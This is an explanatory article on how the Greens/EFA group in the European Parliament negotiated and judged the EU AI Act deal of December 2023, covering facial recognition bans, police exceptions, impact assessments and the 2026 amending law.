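# The Greens/EFA group's reaction to the December 2023 deal on the EU AI Act

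## What the group wanted before the final talks

The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament had campaigned for a full ban on live facial recognition in public places before the final talks on the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The group joins Green parties with the European Free Alliance of regionalist parties, and in the 2019–2024 term it also included the Pirate Party's members of the European Parliament (MEPs). The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, both had to approve an identical text before it could become law. Their negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 8 December 2023.

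The Act sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023), in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, describe a pyramid with four levels. The Act prohibits uses at the top level, where the risk is unacceptable. High-risk systems are legal but carry duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight. Limited-risk systems mainly carry transparency duties, such as telling a chatbot's users that they are talking to a machine, and minimal-risk systems carry few or no duties. Much of the dispute over policing was about which level a given use belonged to, and how many exceptions a ban could have and still count as a ban.

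Parliament's internal market committee (IMCO) and civil liberties committee (LIBE) shared responsibility for the AI Act. Each had a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts Parliament's position and leads the negotiation. IMCO's was Brando Benifei, an Italian from the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), and LIBE's was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group. Each of the other groups appoints shadow rapporteurs to follow the law and negotiate on its behalf. The Greens/EFA shadow rapporteurs were Kim van Sparrentak, from the Netherlands, in IMCO and Sergey Lagodinsky, from Germany, in LIBE. The Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Sergey Lagodinsky*, a short biography from the German Greens' political foundation, presents them as joint negotiators for the group.

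### Live and retrospective identification

Remote biometric identification means working out who someone is from a distance, without their participation, by comparing their face or other bodily feature with a database. Unlocking a phone with one's face is different because the phone only checks whether the person holding it is the owner.

In real-time identification, a camera at a railway station entrance might compare each passing face with a list of wanted people and alert an officer while the person is still nearby. Retrospective identification works on recordings. A week after a robbery, for example, a detective might run the robber's face from the shop's footage through a database of police photographs. The law's term for this is "post-remote" identification.

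Real-time identification differs from later identification in the length of the delay. The Commission's proposal treated identification after a short delay as real-time, so that police could not escape the rules by briefly holding footage back. The AI-Regulation Chair collected the proposal's clauses on the subject in *Facial Recognition* (2021). The proposal's preamble, which EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* reproduces, also defined public places. These included shops, cinemas and most transport infrastructure, even where people need a ticket, but not homes, offices or online spaces.

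### The campaign for a ban

The group used a broader term, biometric mass surveillance, for indiscriminate biometric monitoring of people in public. The Act has no such category. On its campaign page, *Fighting for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces*, Greens/EFA asked for a ban on cameras that identify people in the street or at demonstrations, follow their movements or monitor their mood. The ban would not cover face unlock on phones. The group had an early success on 6 October 2021, when Parliament adopted a report on AI in criminal law that called for a ban on police biometric processing leading to mass surveillance in public spaces. Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party MEP and the group's shadow rapporteur on that report, said in *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021) that the AI Act should now put such a ban into law. Later that month the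 group published a study of existing practice in the member states. It also produced an interactive map of deployments and a browser game about avoiding surveillance systems, and held public events, including one in Milan. Before the Paris Olympics, 41 MEPs from several groups wrote to the French Parliament to oppose the planned automated surveillance of people's behaviour in public.

In the October 2021 release, Greens/EFA put the error rates of facial surveillance at up to 99%, without saying what the figure measured. The figure is quite possible if it means the share of alerts that are false. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, one of them is on the police's list, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. The police get about 100 false alerts and at most one true one, so roughly 99% of the alerts are wrong, even though the software judged 99.9% of the faces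 correctly. That supports the group's complaint about innocent people being stopped, but it doesn't mean that the software misreads nearly every face.

### Three starting texts

The Commission's proposal prohibited live identification by police in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police could use it where strictly necessary to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety; and to find or prosecute suspects in 32 kinds of offence, if national law set a maximum sentence of at least three years. The offences, taken from the EU's rules on the European arrest warrant, range from terrorism and murder to swindling and product piracy. Each use needed prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, though in urgent cases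 police could ask for it during or after the use. The exceptions applied only in countries that wrote them into national law. The proposal also allowed retrospective identification, which it classed as high-risk.

Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of civil society organisations, thought this ban was weak. In *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* (2022), written for the digital rights network EDRi, the coalition objected that the proposal left out retrospective use, which it considered far more common, and that the exceptions could serve as a blueprint for the practice the ban was supposed to stop. It also pointed out that the ban applied only to the police, so a supermarket or a local council could continue the practice. This was true of the ban, but the EU's existing data protection rules still applied to supermarkets and councils and already restricted their use of biometric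 data.

The Council adopted its position, called a "general approach", on 6 December 2022. The text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), kept the structure of the Commission's proposal but loosened several parts of it. A threat no longer had to be imminent, and it could be a threat to health or to critical infrastructure. Police could also search for suspects in specific offences outside the list of 32 if these carried a maximum sentence of at least five years. The text excluded national security from the Act. The Council was slightly stricter than the Commission on urgent cases, requiring police to request authorisation while the system was running and to stop at once if it was refused.

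heise online's *AI Regulation*, a news report on the Council's decision, picked out two further changes. Prisons and border control areas no longer counted as public places, and officers could use the technology on a person who refused to give their identity during a check or could not prove it. Breyer warned there that the text would justify permanent facial surveillance, because the police are always looking for thousands of victims and suspects. That is a serious problem for any exception defined by its purpose. The Council's answer, so far as it had one, lay in the authorisation and in the required limits on time, place and persons, and how much those would restrain the police depended on the national laws and the judges applying them.

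Parliament came to support a full ban gradually. When committee members tabled amendments in June 2022, the coalition counted 24 MEPs from five groups, including Benifei, who asked for a ban on all remote biometric identification in public places, and another 18 who wanted to ban only live use. Tudorache had earlier thought the technology had a legitimate role in policing, but by September he and most of Renew had changed their minds. Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* reported that Renew, the Greens and the S&D together gave a ban a majority. The two committees adopted their draft position on 11 May 2023, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions.

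In return for its support, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) had secured an exception that let police use retrospective identification to prosecute serious crimes, with a court's authorisation. In June it nevertheless surprised the other groups by reopening the question of live identification, with amendments close to the Commission's exceptions. In the debate of 13 June, reported in Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’*, Geoffroy Didier, a French EPP member, accused the left and the centre of putting ideology before the protection of children and the fight against terrorism. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian from the S&D, replied that people who wanted to hide from the cameras would manage it and innocent people would suffer the consequences. The next day MEPs rejected the EPP's exceptions and kept the ban by 335 votes to 235, then adopted the whole position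 by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, 14 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live use by police in public places | Ban with three exceptions | Ban with wider exceptions | Full ban |
| Suspects police may look for live | 32 kinds of offence, maximum sentence of at least three years | The same, plus other specific offences with a maximum of at least five years | None |
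| Live use by anyone else | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Full ban |
| Retrospective use | Legal, as high-risk | Legal, as high-risk | Ban, except for police prosecuting serious crimes with a court's authorisation |

Any later claim of winning or losing depends on which text the final deal is compared with. Every police exception in the deal is a loss compared with Parliament's text, while a shorter list of offences is a gain compared with the Council's. The same deal could improve on the Commission's text on one issue and fall short of it on another.

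### What the group claimed in June 2023

On the day of the vote, the group issued a press release, *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023). In it, Lagodinsky listed bans on biometric mass surveillance, on AI that recognises emotions, gender or sexual orientation, and on predictive policing software, which forecasts crime from profiles, places or past offences. He called the bans a big win for the group and said none of them had been in the Commission's proposal.

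He was right about predictive policing and emotion recognition. The Commission had proposed to keep emotion recognition legal, requiring its users to inform the people exposed to it and classing systems for detecting emotions as high-risk when police, migration or border authorities used them. He overstated the case on facial recognition, since the Commission had already proposed to ban live police use, although exceptions weakened that ban. Parliament removed the exceptions, extended the ban to everyone else and restricted retrospective use. The group's statement that MEPs had voted to "fully ban" biometric mass surveillance was accurate for live identification, but Parliament's other restrictions were partial. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the official summary of the June position, lists an exception for retrospective use in serious cases and limits the ban on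 emotion recognition to law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education.

Lagodinsky also took credit for the fundamental rights impact assessment, a written assessment of how certain high-risk systems may affect people's rights, made before the systems go into use. Van Sparrentak credited the group with provisions for monitoring the environmental impact of AI systems, along with design requirements and reporting obligations. She also welcomed Parliament's rules for models like ChatGPT.

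General-purpose AI models, often called "foundation models" in the 2023 debate, can serve many different tasks. Under the committees' draft, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* summarised in May, their providers would have to assess and reduce risks, meet environmental requirements and register in an EU database. Providers of models that generate content would also have to disclose that AI had made it, design the model not to produce illegal content, and publish summaries of copyrighted training material. Van Sparrentak called Parliament the first to demand strict and binding rules of this kind. Her claim holds if she mainly meant that the rules were strict. The Council had included general-purpose AI six months earlier, but it left the detailed requirements to a later act of the Commission and exempted providers who in good faith ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions.

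It is harder to judge how much of this the group achieved itself. On facial recognition, Greens/EFA voted with the S&D, Renew and The Left, and Renew's change of mind produced the majority. The claims about the impact assessment and the environmental provisions are more specific and quite plausible, since shadow rapporteurs help write the compromises, though the other groups' shadow rapporteurs helped write them too. Lagodinsky was content with the result, which he called a reasonable balance between regulation and incentives for innovation.

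### From a position to a package

Parliament's position was a negotiating mandate. The first trilogue began the same evening, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*. A trilogue is a closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text of an EU law. Most EU laws now go through one, and *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) counts 973 such meetings in the 2019–2024 term.

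The rapporteurs lead Parliament's team, which includes the shadow rapporteurs of all groups willing to take part. The country holding the rotating presidency negotiates for the Council, and in the second half of 2023 this was Spain. Both sides work from a four-column document that grows as the talks go on, with one column for each institution's position and one for the compromise wording. Staff deal with the more technical passages between the political meetings. Parliament's team has to report back to the committees after each round, but outsiders see little of the working document while there is still time to influence the result.

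Once negotiators reach a provisional agreement, the responsible committee takes a single vote on the whole text, which then goes to the full Parliament. MEPs can in principle still table amendments there, but passing one would force a new negotiation with the Council and put the agreement at risk. Del Monte notes that doing so would also make it harder for Parliament to reach later deals with the Council. The EU's General Court observed in 2018 that trilogue agreements mostly pass without substantial change.

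Van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky could argue over any line during the talks, but they had no veto, and the governments were pressing for police exceptions that Parliament had voted down. After the deal, their group could realistically only support the whole Act, oppose it or abstain, rather than vote for the impact assessment and against the facial recognition clauses.

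## The final negotiation and the pressure from governments

By October 2023 the negotiators had settled many of the less controversial parts of the AI Act, but had made little progress on police use. On 17 October the Spanish presidency of the Council of the EU suggested a possible package to the other governments' ambassadors. It would accept some of Parliament's additional bans in a limited form, treat the other practices as high-risk and add safeguards. For live identification, it would cut the list of offences from 32 to 16. It would also limit searches for victims to those of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, whereas the Commission's text covered victims of any crime.

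Parliament's lead negotiators also shifted their position. According to Digital Watch's *Leading MEPs push back on EU AI rulebook’s law enforcement section*, Benifei and Tudorache circulated a counter-proposal before the final round, with exceptions for finding victims of certain major crimes and locating suspects in them. If that report is right, Parliament's rapporteurs were by then no longer offering the full ban Greens/EFA had campaigned for.

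On 24 November the presidency asked the ambassadors for a new mandate. It acknowledged the governments' "very limited flexibilities" on the prohibitions, but told them that the Council of the EU would have to accept some form of fundamental rights impact assessment to get a deal. The Council's own position did not require one. The presidency offered a light version, mainly for public bodies, and suggested dropping a six-week consultation for public-sector users. The ambassadors approved the revised mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*.

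### The deadline

Negotiators had little time to spare because Spain's presidency ended on 31 December, European elections were due in June 2024, and experts would still have to finish the text before the formal votes. Drawing on more than 100 internal Council documents, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) report in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* that the presidency was also worried about the far-right gains it expected in the elections and about Hungary taking over the presidency in July 2024.

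Biometric Update's *AI Act stumbles over provisional deal with biometrics among main culprits* warned that the law would probably be shelved if the negotiators missed the deadline. A new Parliament could have taken it up again, though perhaps with a different majority. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said another round would be fine because there were too many significant points to cover in one night. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for the news site Euractiv, told Hendrix (2023) in *Europe Advances Its AI Act* that ministers who ask for more time usually don't want the law at all. But Barrot had a point about the workload, since the agenda listed twelve political topics.

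The deadline probably weakened Parliament's position on facial recognition more than the governments'. Without the Act there would be no EU-wide ban on live identification, only the existing data protection rules, and a government that wanted few limits on its police could accept that.

### Wednesday afternoon to Friday night

The talks began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December and turned first to foundation models. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules, with no sanctions at first. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* traces the dispute to November, when France and Germany argued that the proposed rules would harm home-grown companies such as the French start-up Mistral. Bertuzzi pointed out that one of Mistral's co-founders was a former state secretary with direct access to President Macron.

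The negotiators settled on a compromise close to one the Commission had drafted. Every provider would have to be transparent, for example by publishing a summary of their training content. Models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations would also need evaluation, adversarial testing, measures against systemic risks and reports on serious incidents. The codes of conduct remained, to help providers follow these rules. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed, which is fair, since the three governments had wanted no binding rules.

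Van Sparrentak returned to the dispute in March 2024, after Microsoft had agreed to invest €15 million in Mistral. Techzine quoted her as saying that the Act had "almost collapsed" over the demand that "European champions" face no rules, and that European regulators had been tricked. She exaggerated the demand, because the three governments had offered voluntary codes. But Bertuzzi had also thought, on the weekend of the deal, that the Act came very close to failing over foundation models.

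An official in the room told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators only started on the prohibitions at 6 a.m. on Thursday, after a night of talks. Deutsch (2023), in *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT*, reports that some negotiators dozed off in the hall while others argued about live facial recognition. By then, according to Baccini (2023), in *22 hours not enough*, Parliament's team was under pressure to accept the Council's position on police use almost in full. Benifei had said at an event shortly before the talks that Parliament would have to show some openness to the governments' requests, in return for independent supervision "so that the state does not control itself".

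The negotiators broke off at about 1 p.m. on Thursday, after 22 hours. That day the campaign group AlgorithmWatch published *AI Act drama*, a complaint about the hours and the pressure. It argued that exhausted people should not be deciding on any law, least of all one meant to protect fundamental rights, and urged MEPs to demand better conditions. Both sides were tired, but fatigue probably worked against Parliament's team because it was the one facing pressure to give up its bans.

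The second session began at 9 a.m. on Friday and dealt with prohibited practices and national security. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* describes the two sides spending much of the day in separate rooms, examining proposals between technical meetings. They reached a deal shortly before midnight, after more than 37 hours of talks. Agence Europe thought the Council had the upper hand this time.

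### The Council's list

During the talks, the Council presented a text headed "Prohibitions – final deal". The German news site netzpolitik.org later published the full text, with a commentary by Henning, in *The Member States’ Wish List*. Most of the demands in the text were close to the Council's 2022 position.

Biometric categorisation means sorting people by traits that software infers from their bodies, such as ethnicity or religion. The Council offered to ban categorisation by race, political opinion, trade union membership, belief or sexual orientation, unless the trait had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. Parliament wanted a ban without a police exception. France had argued in a paper of 24 November that police must be able to look for someone displaying a political opinion or religious belief, for instance by wearing a badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism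 or posed a terrorist risk. The presidency's October note had given hate crime as an example. Such a search could help an investigation, but the software has to check everyone in the footage for the badge. The first reports after the deal credited Parliament with winning on this issue, although Maggiore and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the law still left an exception for the police.

On emotion recognition, the Council would accept a ban only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Parliament also wanted to ban it in policing and border control. Denmark's ambassador said on 29 November that any ban had to be proportionate and should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination, and the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took similar positions. The Council's position prevailed, so the ban does not stop a border guard from using software to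 judge an asylum seeker's emotions during an interview.

The Council wanted to keep retrospective identification legal as a high-risk use. Police would have to notify two supervisory authorities, and each country could pass stricter rules. In October the presidency had still suggested requiring independent authorisation to track a known person across several public places, with notification as an alternative. Parliament's June text required a court's authorisation and limited police use to serious crimes. The outcome lay between the two positions. Henning reported that police could search recordings for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime, although nobody outside the talks yet knew which crimes would count.

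The governments' demand for a national security exclusion was the hardest for Parliament to limit. The presidency had warned the ambassadors that Parliament would not accept the exclusion in the Council's 2022 text. The leaked version instead left the governments' powers over national security untouched, whichever body they entrusted with the work, and separately excluded systems used only for military or defence purposes. France had told the other ambassadors in November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence had to stay "at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later backed it. According to eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act*, the provisional deal kept both the protection of national security powers and the military and defence exclusion.

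The governments argued that the EU treaties already leave national security to them. Bertuzzi objected that the exemption was broader than the treaties' definition, and that writing it into the Act would let national courts apply it without the same scrutiny from the EU's Court of Justice. A source on Parliament's side told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemption was one of the toughest battles and "we lost it". The Court may still narrow the exemption. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, pointed to rulings from 2020 and 2022 in which the Court held that private companies working on national security remain subject to EU law.

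Predictive policing was also on the list. The Council would ban police from placing someone under investigation solely because of a system's prediction, without reasonable suspicion or a meaningful human assessment. Parliament wanted to ban such predictions about individuals and groups altogether. Spain had its own interest because its police already used predictive software, and its ambassador had defended the practice in October as an important tool. Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland also opposed a complete ban. According to Bertuzzi, the deal banned systems that assess a person's traits to predict whether they will commit a crime, but not the analysis of aggregate crime data.

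The Council did accept Parliament's ban on building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or from surveillance cameras. Governments had signalled in October that they were open to the ban.

### Live identification and the case for exceptions

The leaked text kept the Commission's three kinds of exception for live identification, but cut the list of offences to 19. Compared with the presidency's October list of 16, the Council had removed racism and xenophobia and added computer crime, environmental crime, the seizure of aircraft or ships, and trafficking in cultural goods. This was still too short for France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary, which had pressed for a longer list in late November. Greece had asked for prisons and border zones to be exempt from any ban. The final law lists 16 offences, including environmental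 crime.

The governments argued that police needed these tools to find victims, stop terrorist attacks and pursue serious criminals. Their case is strongest when police must act within minutes. If someone abducts a child and takes her through a railway station, a camera alert could let officers reach her before the train leaves, whereas searching the recordings the next day might be too late. The case is much weaker for trafficking in cultural goods, where police can usually work from recordings and other evidence. The Council's proposal included both uses, which Parliament's full ban would have prohibited.

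Svenja Hahn, a German MEP who negotiated for Renew, blamed the governments for the loss of the full ban. In a statement that Reuters (2023) carried on 9 December, she said they had wanted to use biometric surveillance with as little regulation as possible. She added, "Only the German government had called for a ban." That government was a coalition of her own party, the liberal FDP, the Social Democrats, and Lagodinsky's party, the Greens.

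The German part of her statement is well supported. Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act biometrics use* reported that Berlin favoured a ban on live identification in public but wanted to keep retrospective use legal. Yet Germany had joined the unanimous vote for the Council's position in December 2022, while stating that it still saw room for improvement. In August 2023 the Bundesregierung (2023), the German federal government, told the Bundestag that EU law should not rule out retrospective identification, for example when police evaluate evidence. It did not directly answer when asked whether it supported the clause that let each country authorise live identification.

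Germany was not the only government with serious doubts about the exceptions for live identification. When the Council adopted the Act in May 2024, Austria declared that these exceptions went too far and that the safeguards did not remove its concerns. Its declaration, printed in the Council of the EU's *Entwurf einer Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2024), added that retrospective identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation should be among the practices prohibited in principle. Austria therefore went further than Germany on retrospective use. Hahn may still have been right that no other government asked for a complete ban on live use, because Austria objected to the breadth of the exceptions but did not say that there should be none.

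### Who gave way

Five days after the deal, another campaign group, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), complained more specifically about the talks in *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). It said the presidency had used the morning after a sleepless night to press for far-reaching compromises on policing and national security that had not come up in preparatory meetings. The presidency's notes make it doubtful that this was true of the whole package. For example, the October note already included the police exception for biometric categorisation, and the two sides had explored possible compromises on the prohibitions at their meeting on 24 October. But some of the exact wording may well have been new to Parliament's team.

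It is hard to establish who gave way on what. Several governments set out their demands at the ambassadors' meeting of 29 November, but the public record by the Council of the EU (2023) has only one line on the Act: the committee "started preparing a revised mandate". The details come from leaked papers and anonymous participants. Bertuzzi found some of his sources too exhausted to remember what they had agreed twelve hours earlier, and some articles had no agreed text yet.

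Henning, drawing on Euractiv's reporting, writes that Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the S&D group, seem to have supported the Council's demands for a time. García Pérez's party governed Spain and wanted the Spanish presidency to end successfully. Benifei opposed the demands, and Parliament's team eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more prohibitions. Henning does not mention van Sparrentak or Lagodinsky in this account.

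The presidency had told the governments in November that the impact assessment was closely linked to the prohibitions and the police exceptions, so the negotiators may have traded concessions among them. They may also have traded binding rules on foundation models for concessions on policing, though the order of the agenda is weak evidence for that. The published texts don't show whether Van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky resisted the police exceptions until Friday night or accepted them earlier in return for something else.

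## What the group counted as won and lost

On 9 December 2023, the day after the deal, van Sparrentak told Reuters that Europe would not follow "the Chinese surveillance state" and that, after a "huge battle with the EU countries", the negotiators had "restricted" the use of surveillance systems. In a free society, she added, people should be able to walk down the street or go to a festival without the government constantly following them. "Restricted" was accurate, but in June her group had announced a vote to "fully ban" biometric mass surveillance. Hahn, Renew's negotiator, made a bigger claim that day, saying they had prevented biometric mass surveillance, although she conceded that a complete ban on live identification had not been possible.

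Van Sparrentak spoke about the rest of the law in Computable's *Europarlementariër Kim van Sparrentak (GroenLinks)*, a Dutch interview from the weeks after the deal, when officials were still writing up the text. She thought lobbying had weakened the law considerably and that the big technology companies should be very pleased. The Greens had wanted more rules. But she told businesses that the law would ban very little, and rejected a claim by the consultancy KPMG that nearly all the AI organisations were developing or introducing would count as high-risk. She was answering critics who accused the EU of regulating everything to death, so she had reason to stress how much the law left unregulated.

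### Two accounts from March 2024

Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024. That day Erik Marquardt, a German Green MEP, published *The world's first AI law*, which listed what the group had gained and given up. Marquardt (2024) wrote that the group was satisfied with the outcome despite "considerable concessions", including the lack of a ban on biometric surveillance, serious shortcomings in how the Act classifies high-risk systems, and broad exemptions for law enforcement.

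His list of successes is longer, but several entries were already in the Commission's 2021 proposal. These include the high-risk category, the duty to label deepfakes, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under an authority's supervision. The group may still have helped improve these provisions.

Marquardt also lists a ban on real-time identification in public places as a success and the lack of a ban on biometric surveillance as a concession. Both can be true, because biometric surveillance also includes searches of recorded footage. But he does not mention in his list of successes that the real-time ban has exceptions for the police, so someone who read only that list would think the group had got the ban it campaigned for.

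Lagodinsky was more careful in the group's press release on the vote, saying that the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust" but that the group had substantially improved the Commission's proposal. In June 2023 he had celebrated Parliament's much stricter position. By comparing the final law with the Commission's text instead, he could present several rules as improvements even though they were weaker than the ones his group had voted for.

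### Won

The fundamental rights impact assessment is the group's clearest win outside facial recognition, since the Council's position had not required one. Before using most high-risk systems, public bodies and companies that provide public services must set out how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how staff will oversee it. They must then report the results to a national authority. The duty also covers banks that use AI to assess creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life and health policies.

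Parliament had wanted almost every organisation that uses a high-risk system to carry out an assessment. Under the final rule, a private company that screens job applicants with AI usually doesn't have to carry one out. Lagodinsky's claim in March 2024 was consistent with this, since he spoke of assessments for "certain AI deployers" ("deployers" is the Act's term for organisations that use a system).

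*AI Act deal*, a statement by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, also treated the assessment as a big win, though it credited the advocacy of civil society organisations. It welcomed people's right to ask for an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system affects their rights, and their right to complain to an authority.

Van Sparrentak went further in the March release, saying that people would "never again stand empty handed against a computer", as they had in the Dutch child benefits scandal. In that scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The new rights would help a parent in that position find out what part the software had played. But the right to an explanation applies only if the system counts as high-risk, and an explanation does not by itself stop an authority from demanding the money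 back.

### Partly won

The ban on emotion recognition covers work and education but not policing or border control, which the group had also wanted it to cover. Employers may not use software to judge from workers' faces whether they are bored or angry, and schools may not do this to pupils. In March, Lagodinsky correctly described the result as a ban on emotion surveillance of "students and employees".

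The Act's ban on predictive policing covers predictions that a person will commit a crime when these are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may not identify someone as a likely burglar just because software has scored their age, address and character. They may still use software to help assess a person already linked to a burglary by objective facts, or to forecast which streets burglars will target next. Parliament's June text would also have banned predictions based on location. Lagodinsky again described the result modestly, referring to "certain instances of predictive policing", and AlgorithmWatch also called the ban partial.

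The group got binding rules for general-purpose AI models, but the duty to assess and reduce risks applies only to the most powerful ones. Parliament had wanted it to apply to all of them. In the Computable interview, van Sparrentak defended the lighter treatment of Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. She said their models reached fewer people and could do less, and would move into the stricter class if they grew. The same article reports the opposite view of three Dutch professors, Corien Prins, Natali Helberger and José van Dijck, who concluded that most models would remain largely unregulated.

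Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch's executive director, was glad the law did not leave large models to self-regulation, but called the duties "rather minimal". His organisation had also wanted rights for click workers, the people who label training data for low pay. In March van Sparrentak said the largest models would have to be "fully tested" before entering the EU. The Act requires testing, but developers run the tests themselves and don't need an authority's approval before releasing a model.

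The environmental duties shrank more than the group's statements suggest. In June 2023 Parliament wanted high-risk systems to be able to record their energy use, and impact assessments to consider harm to the environment. The final Act includes neither requirement. Developers of general-purpose models must document a model's actual or estimated energy consumption and show this to the authorities on request. Van Sparrentak said these developers would have to be more transparent about energy. That is true towards regulators, but the Act does not require developers to publish the figure.

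### Lost

The group's members disagreed most about migration. In the March release, Lagodinsky said the Act treats AI used for migration purposes as high-risk and attaches certain obligations to it. Marquardt wrote the same day that the attempt to regulate AI in border protection had failed and that the Act would help prevent the risks only to a limited extent. He was thinking of automated risk assessments, surveillance with drones and sensors, and software that helps process asylum applications. An error in these systems can contribute to an authority sending someone back to a country where they are in danger.

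Marquardt's judgement is the better one, because the Commission had already proposed to treat many of these uses, including lie detectors, as high-risk. The Act leaves lie detectors legal at borders, subject to the high-risk duties. Parliament shared responsibility for the loss with governments. When it adopted its position, the digital rights group Access Now welcomed the surveillance bans but complained in *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023) that they did not protect migrants at the borders. Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak therefore entered the trilogue with a weaker mandate on migration than on facial recognition.

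The group also lost ground on who decides whether a system is high-risk. The Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, but a developer can conclude that its own system falls outside the high-risk rules, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that only sorts job applications by date might be exempt, but software that profiles the applicants never is. The developer has to document its reasoning and register the system, but it does not need approval. AlgorithmWatch considered this a major loophole.

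Van Sparrentak said this extra filter would not exist without industry lobbying. Her account omits that Parliament's June text already let developers argue that a listed system posed no significant risk, though they had to notify the national authority, which then had three months to object. The final deal removed that check and left the first decision to the developer, who has an interest in avoiding the duties.

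The exemptions for police go beyond facial recognition. Public bodies generally have to register their high-risk systems in a public database, so a journalist can look up what a welfare office uses. Police, migration and border authorities register theirs in a section that the public cannot see. In urgent cases, police can also start using a high-risk system that has not passed the usual checks, and request authorisation during or after its use. There may be good operational reasons for some secrecy, but it makes misuse harder to discover in the areas where Marquardt and AlgorithmWatch were most worried about it.

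Civil society groups largely agreed with Greens/EFA about which protections were new, but were less satisfied with the deal as a whole. The day after the deal, EDRi accepted in *EU AI Act* (2023) that the negotiators had won some protections, but thought the Act had not lived up to its potential. AlgorithmWatch warned that nobody could assess the bans properly before seeing the final text.

### The vote

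Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote, a website that compiles Parliament's voting records, 58 Greens/EFA members voted for it, six voted against and eight did not vote. None abstained, unlike Hahn and several other German liberals. The Left, which had sided with the Greens on facial recognition in June 2023, voted 21 to 4 against the Act, with 4 abstentions.

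Lagodinsky, van Sparrentak and Marquardt all voted in favour. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists the six opponents as Benoît Biteau, Patrick Breyer, Damien Carême, Markéta Gregorová, Marcel Kolaja and Mikuláš Peksa. Biteau and Carême were French members of the group, and the other four were its Pirate Party MEPs. Marquardt wrote that "we as a group" were satisfied, which was the view of a large majority but not of the Pirates.

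### The 2026 amending law

The Commission proposed to amend the Act in November 2025, before most of the duties for high-risk systems applied. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is often called the AI Omnibus and entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to its preamble, technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the bodies needed to check systems.

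The biggest change is a delay. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that high-risk systems used in biometrics, policing, border management, employment and education now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. AI built into products has until 2 August 2028. The delay also applies to the impact assessment and to the migration duties that Lagodinsky had mentioned, but not to the bans or the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2025.

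Greens/EFA opposed the proposal's purpose from the start. In *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU*, issued on 26 March 2026, the group called the proposal deregulation "under the pretext of cutting red tape". Van Sparrentak was particularly worried about a plan by German Christian Democrats to take medical devices, toys, smartwatches and smart glasses out of the Act. The final law moved only machinery to separate safety rules, but it lets the Commission limit duplicate requirements for other products if their own safety laws protect people equally well. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Bracy that such later decisions could undermine the existing safeguards.

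A new definition of "safety component" adds to the group's earlier loss on classification. AI that serves as a safety component of a product can count as high-risk, and whether it qualifies as one now depends on the purpose the developer gives it. A function meant only to assist the user or improve performance normally does not qualify, unless its failure could endanger health or safety. However, the negotiators restored the registration duty for developers who decide that their system is not high-risk, a duty the Commission had wanted to drop.

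After the provisional deal of 7 May, Greens/EFA said in *AI trilogue* (2026) that the impact assessment, energy reporting and rules for models like ChatGPT had been "left protected". This fairly describes their content but omits the delay, which lets a welfare office use a high-risk system for another 16 months without having to assess its effects on people's rights.

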